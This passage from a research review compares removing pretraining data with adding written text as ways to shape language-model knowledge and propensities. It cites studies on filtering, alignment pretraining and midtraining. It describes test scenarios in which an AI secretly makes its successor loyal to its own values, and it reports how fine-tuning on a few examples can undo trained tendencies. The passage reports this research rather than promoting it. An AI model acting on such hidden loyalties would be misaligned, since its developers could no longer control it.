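O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize from this evidence that filtering can build a robust safeguard against knowledge that is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents, such as scientific and engineering facts, but not against propensities that need no precise knowledge, such as toxicity, attempted compliance with harmful requests, and acting on a particular set of principles. They suspect that the idea that bad data can make a model safer applies only to propensities.

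A filtered model needs a specific fact to say which mutation lets a certain virus spread through the air, and ordinary English text won't supply that fact if the filter has caught every document that contains it. To insult someone, the model needs only words that appear in novels, news reports and dictionaries, and a sentence pattern that it uses all the time for other purposes. Complying with a harmful request takes even less, since the model can learn to follow requests from harmless ones. Filtering also adds no examples of refusal, which the model has to learn from somewhere.

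*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* uses information theory to show that if a filter removes every harmful document, the model's weights contain no information about that particular collection. It also notes that safe text can still support the harmful task. Safe text may offer little support for learning a virology fact, but it offers nearly everything needed to write an insult.

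Filtering may remove a tendency in the same technical sense as it removes a fact and still give almost no protection, because tendencies are so easy to teach. By the standard used so far, a capability is gone if drawing it out takes about as much effort as teaching it from scratch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with no exposure to abuse needs 100 examples to become abusive, and that a filtered model also needs 100. The ratio is 1, so the filter has removed the tendency as completely as any filter could, yet somebody could write 100 insults in an afternoon. O'Brien and colleagues don't make the argument in this form, but it follows from the definition and would account for their result.

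Having the knowledge concentrated in a small subset of documents seems less essential. Medicine was spread through most of the documents in Rathi and Radford's corpus, but a sufficiently fine filter could still work.

Rathi and Radford's work also shows that a model does not always have to see dangerous text to handle it. Their token-replacement model was better than the unfiltered one at refusing health questions, though they expected no such benefit for toxicity.

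The evidence for the hypothesis comes from experiments that used different models, filters and outcome measures. The biology models had 6.9 billion parameters and no instruction training, while the models in the toxicity and compliance experiments had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and in some cases had been through safety training. One filter discarded about 9% of documents, and another kept only text with no detectable harm. The outcomes measured were exam answers, toxicity ratings and compliance. None of these studies ran the fairer test of removing virology and abuse from the same corpus, then measuring how much training a model needs to regain each.

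### Filtering text about AI

One experiment comes closer, because it used models of the same size and design as *Deep Ignorance* and a similarly severe filter, but the filter targeted a propensity. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which O'Brien also worked on, tested whether what people write about AI affects how a model behaves when it is told that it is an AI. The web contains many stories and papers about AIs that deceive people or seize power, and a model might learn from them what an AI is expected to do.

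The researchers used word lists to remove documents about AI and about sinister non-human intelligences, such as the computer HAL 9000. This cut 9.3% of the pretraining documents. They also trained models on unfiltered text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations chose either well or badly. The unfiltered comparison model started from the same pretraining run as the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

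To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the goals the developers specified, or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers counted choices like the second as misaligned. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on questions whose scenarios also appeared in the added documents. Post-training consisted of instruction fine-tuning and preference training, both of which included safety examples.

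| Text about AI | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| AIs behaving badly, added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| AIs behaving badly, added only near the end | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| AIs behaving well, added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Filtered, with AIs behaving well added throughout | 4.2% | 15.6% |

Filtering changed a tendency here by nearly 14 points in the base models. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no documents, filtering lowered the rate from 40% to 22%. These results count against a broad version of the hypothesis, in which filtering has no useful effect on tendencies.

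After post-training, the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank to about four points, or as much as ten when the prompt began by stating that the model was an AI assistant. Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and most of that effect lasted. Even on the second set of questions, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action only 6% of the time before post-training and 10% after.

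Toxicity and expectations about AI may also be different kinds of tendency. To choose between two actions as "an AI", a base model predicts what an AI would do, using what it learned from a limited body of writing that a word list can largely find. That tendency depends on something like knowledge, whereas an insult doesn't depend on any belief that a filter could withhold. If so, filtering should work on tendencies to the extent that they depend on specific information. This is an untested guess, but it would refine O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis without rejecting it.

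The result in the third row of the table resembles Li and colleagues' 4chan result. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to the bad behaviour may have made it easier for post-training to target. But when the same kind of text came only near the end of base training, the model still behaved worse than the unfiltered one after post-training. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference, and pretraining was too expensive for them to repeat runs and measure how much the results vary by chance.

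The model also chooses between two written options in these tests, so the results don't show what it would do with tools and a long task. The good examples closely resembled the test questions, with about 2,800 documents for each question in the first set. Fictional stories about kind and helpful AIs, which resembled the questions much less, were not nearly as effective.

Tice and colleagues did not fine-tune the filtered model on accounts of misbehaving AIs to see how quickly the tendency would return. They report that the effects of pretraining lasted through further training on harmless tasks. But pretraining on good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

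### How firmly added text holds

Some researchers are more optimistic about shaping propensities in pretraining. In 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up a consensus on AI safety research priorities in Singapore. They wrote that pretraining data engineering can build strong safeguards against both harmful capabilities and harmful propensities. Stephen Casper, who led the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, was a lead writer.

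This conflicts with the hypothesis less than it first appears to. Data engineering includes adding and rewriting text, and the contributors' cited studies include Maini and colleagues' and Tice and colleagues', where most of the effect came from the added text. The contributors also acknowledge that nobody yet understands which types of capability data curation works for. Their statement supports intervening in pretraining to influence tendencies, but it doesn't show that deleting toxic documents is the way to do it.

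Other recent experiments support adding text. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models given 500 million tokens of safety-related text at the end of pretraining with models given the same amount of ordinary web text. Later training eroded refusals less in the models given safety text. Their erosion score was 35.7, compared with 51.2, on one set of unsafe requests and 7.2, compared with 11.8, on another. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written statement of how the model should behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning afterward could end up with different values, depending on which statement their documents discussed.

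The effects seem to weaken as tests differ more from the training text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak et al., March 2026) trained a model about the size of o4-mini on roughly 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' artificial documents, then trained it in maths, coding and reasoning without any safety examples. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the version trained on documents about good AIs did best and the version trained on documents about bad AIs did worst, but the differences were smaller than in the original study.

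In more realistic conversations, both models behaved about equally well, and somewhat better than a model trained on neither kind of document. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. The OpenAI team suggests that documents of either kind may make the issue of misbehaviour more prominent to the model, so it learns good behaviour faster in later training. Li and colleagues' 4chan text may have helped for a similar reason.

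Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how much it takes to overturn a tendency learned from added text. They used models of up to 110 billion parameters, so small model size does not explain their results. In their main experiment, a model chose ships for trading voyages in an invented world. It had trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, even when a cheaper ship is available. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

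They repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the dispatcher put profit first. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still recite the charter's rules and claimed to prefer them about as often as before, so it had kept the knowledge from the added text but lost the tendency to act on it.

The 164 examples aren't directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in the biology experiments, because Baines and colleagues reversed a preference between two options that the model already understood, while O'Brien and colleagues' attack had to teach the model facts. The other 98% of the examples were consistent with either motive, so the 164 only had to show the model which one to follow, much as a single demonstration could unlock hidden skills in the password-locked models.
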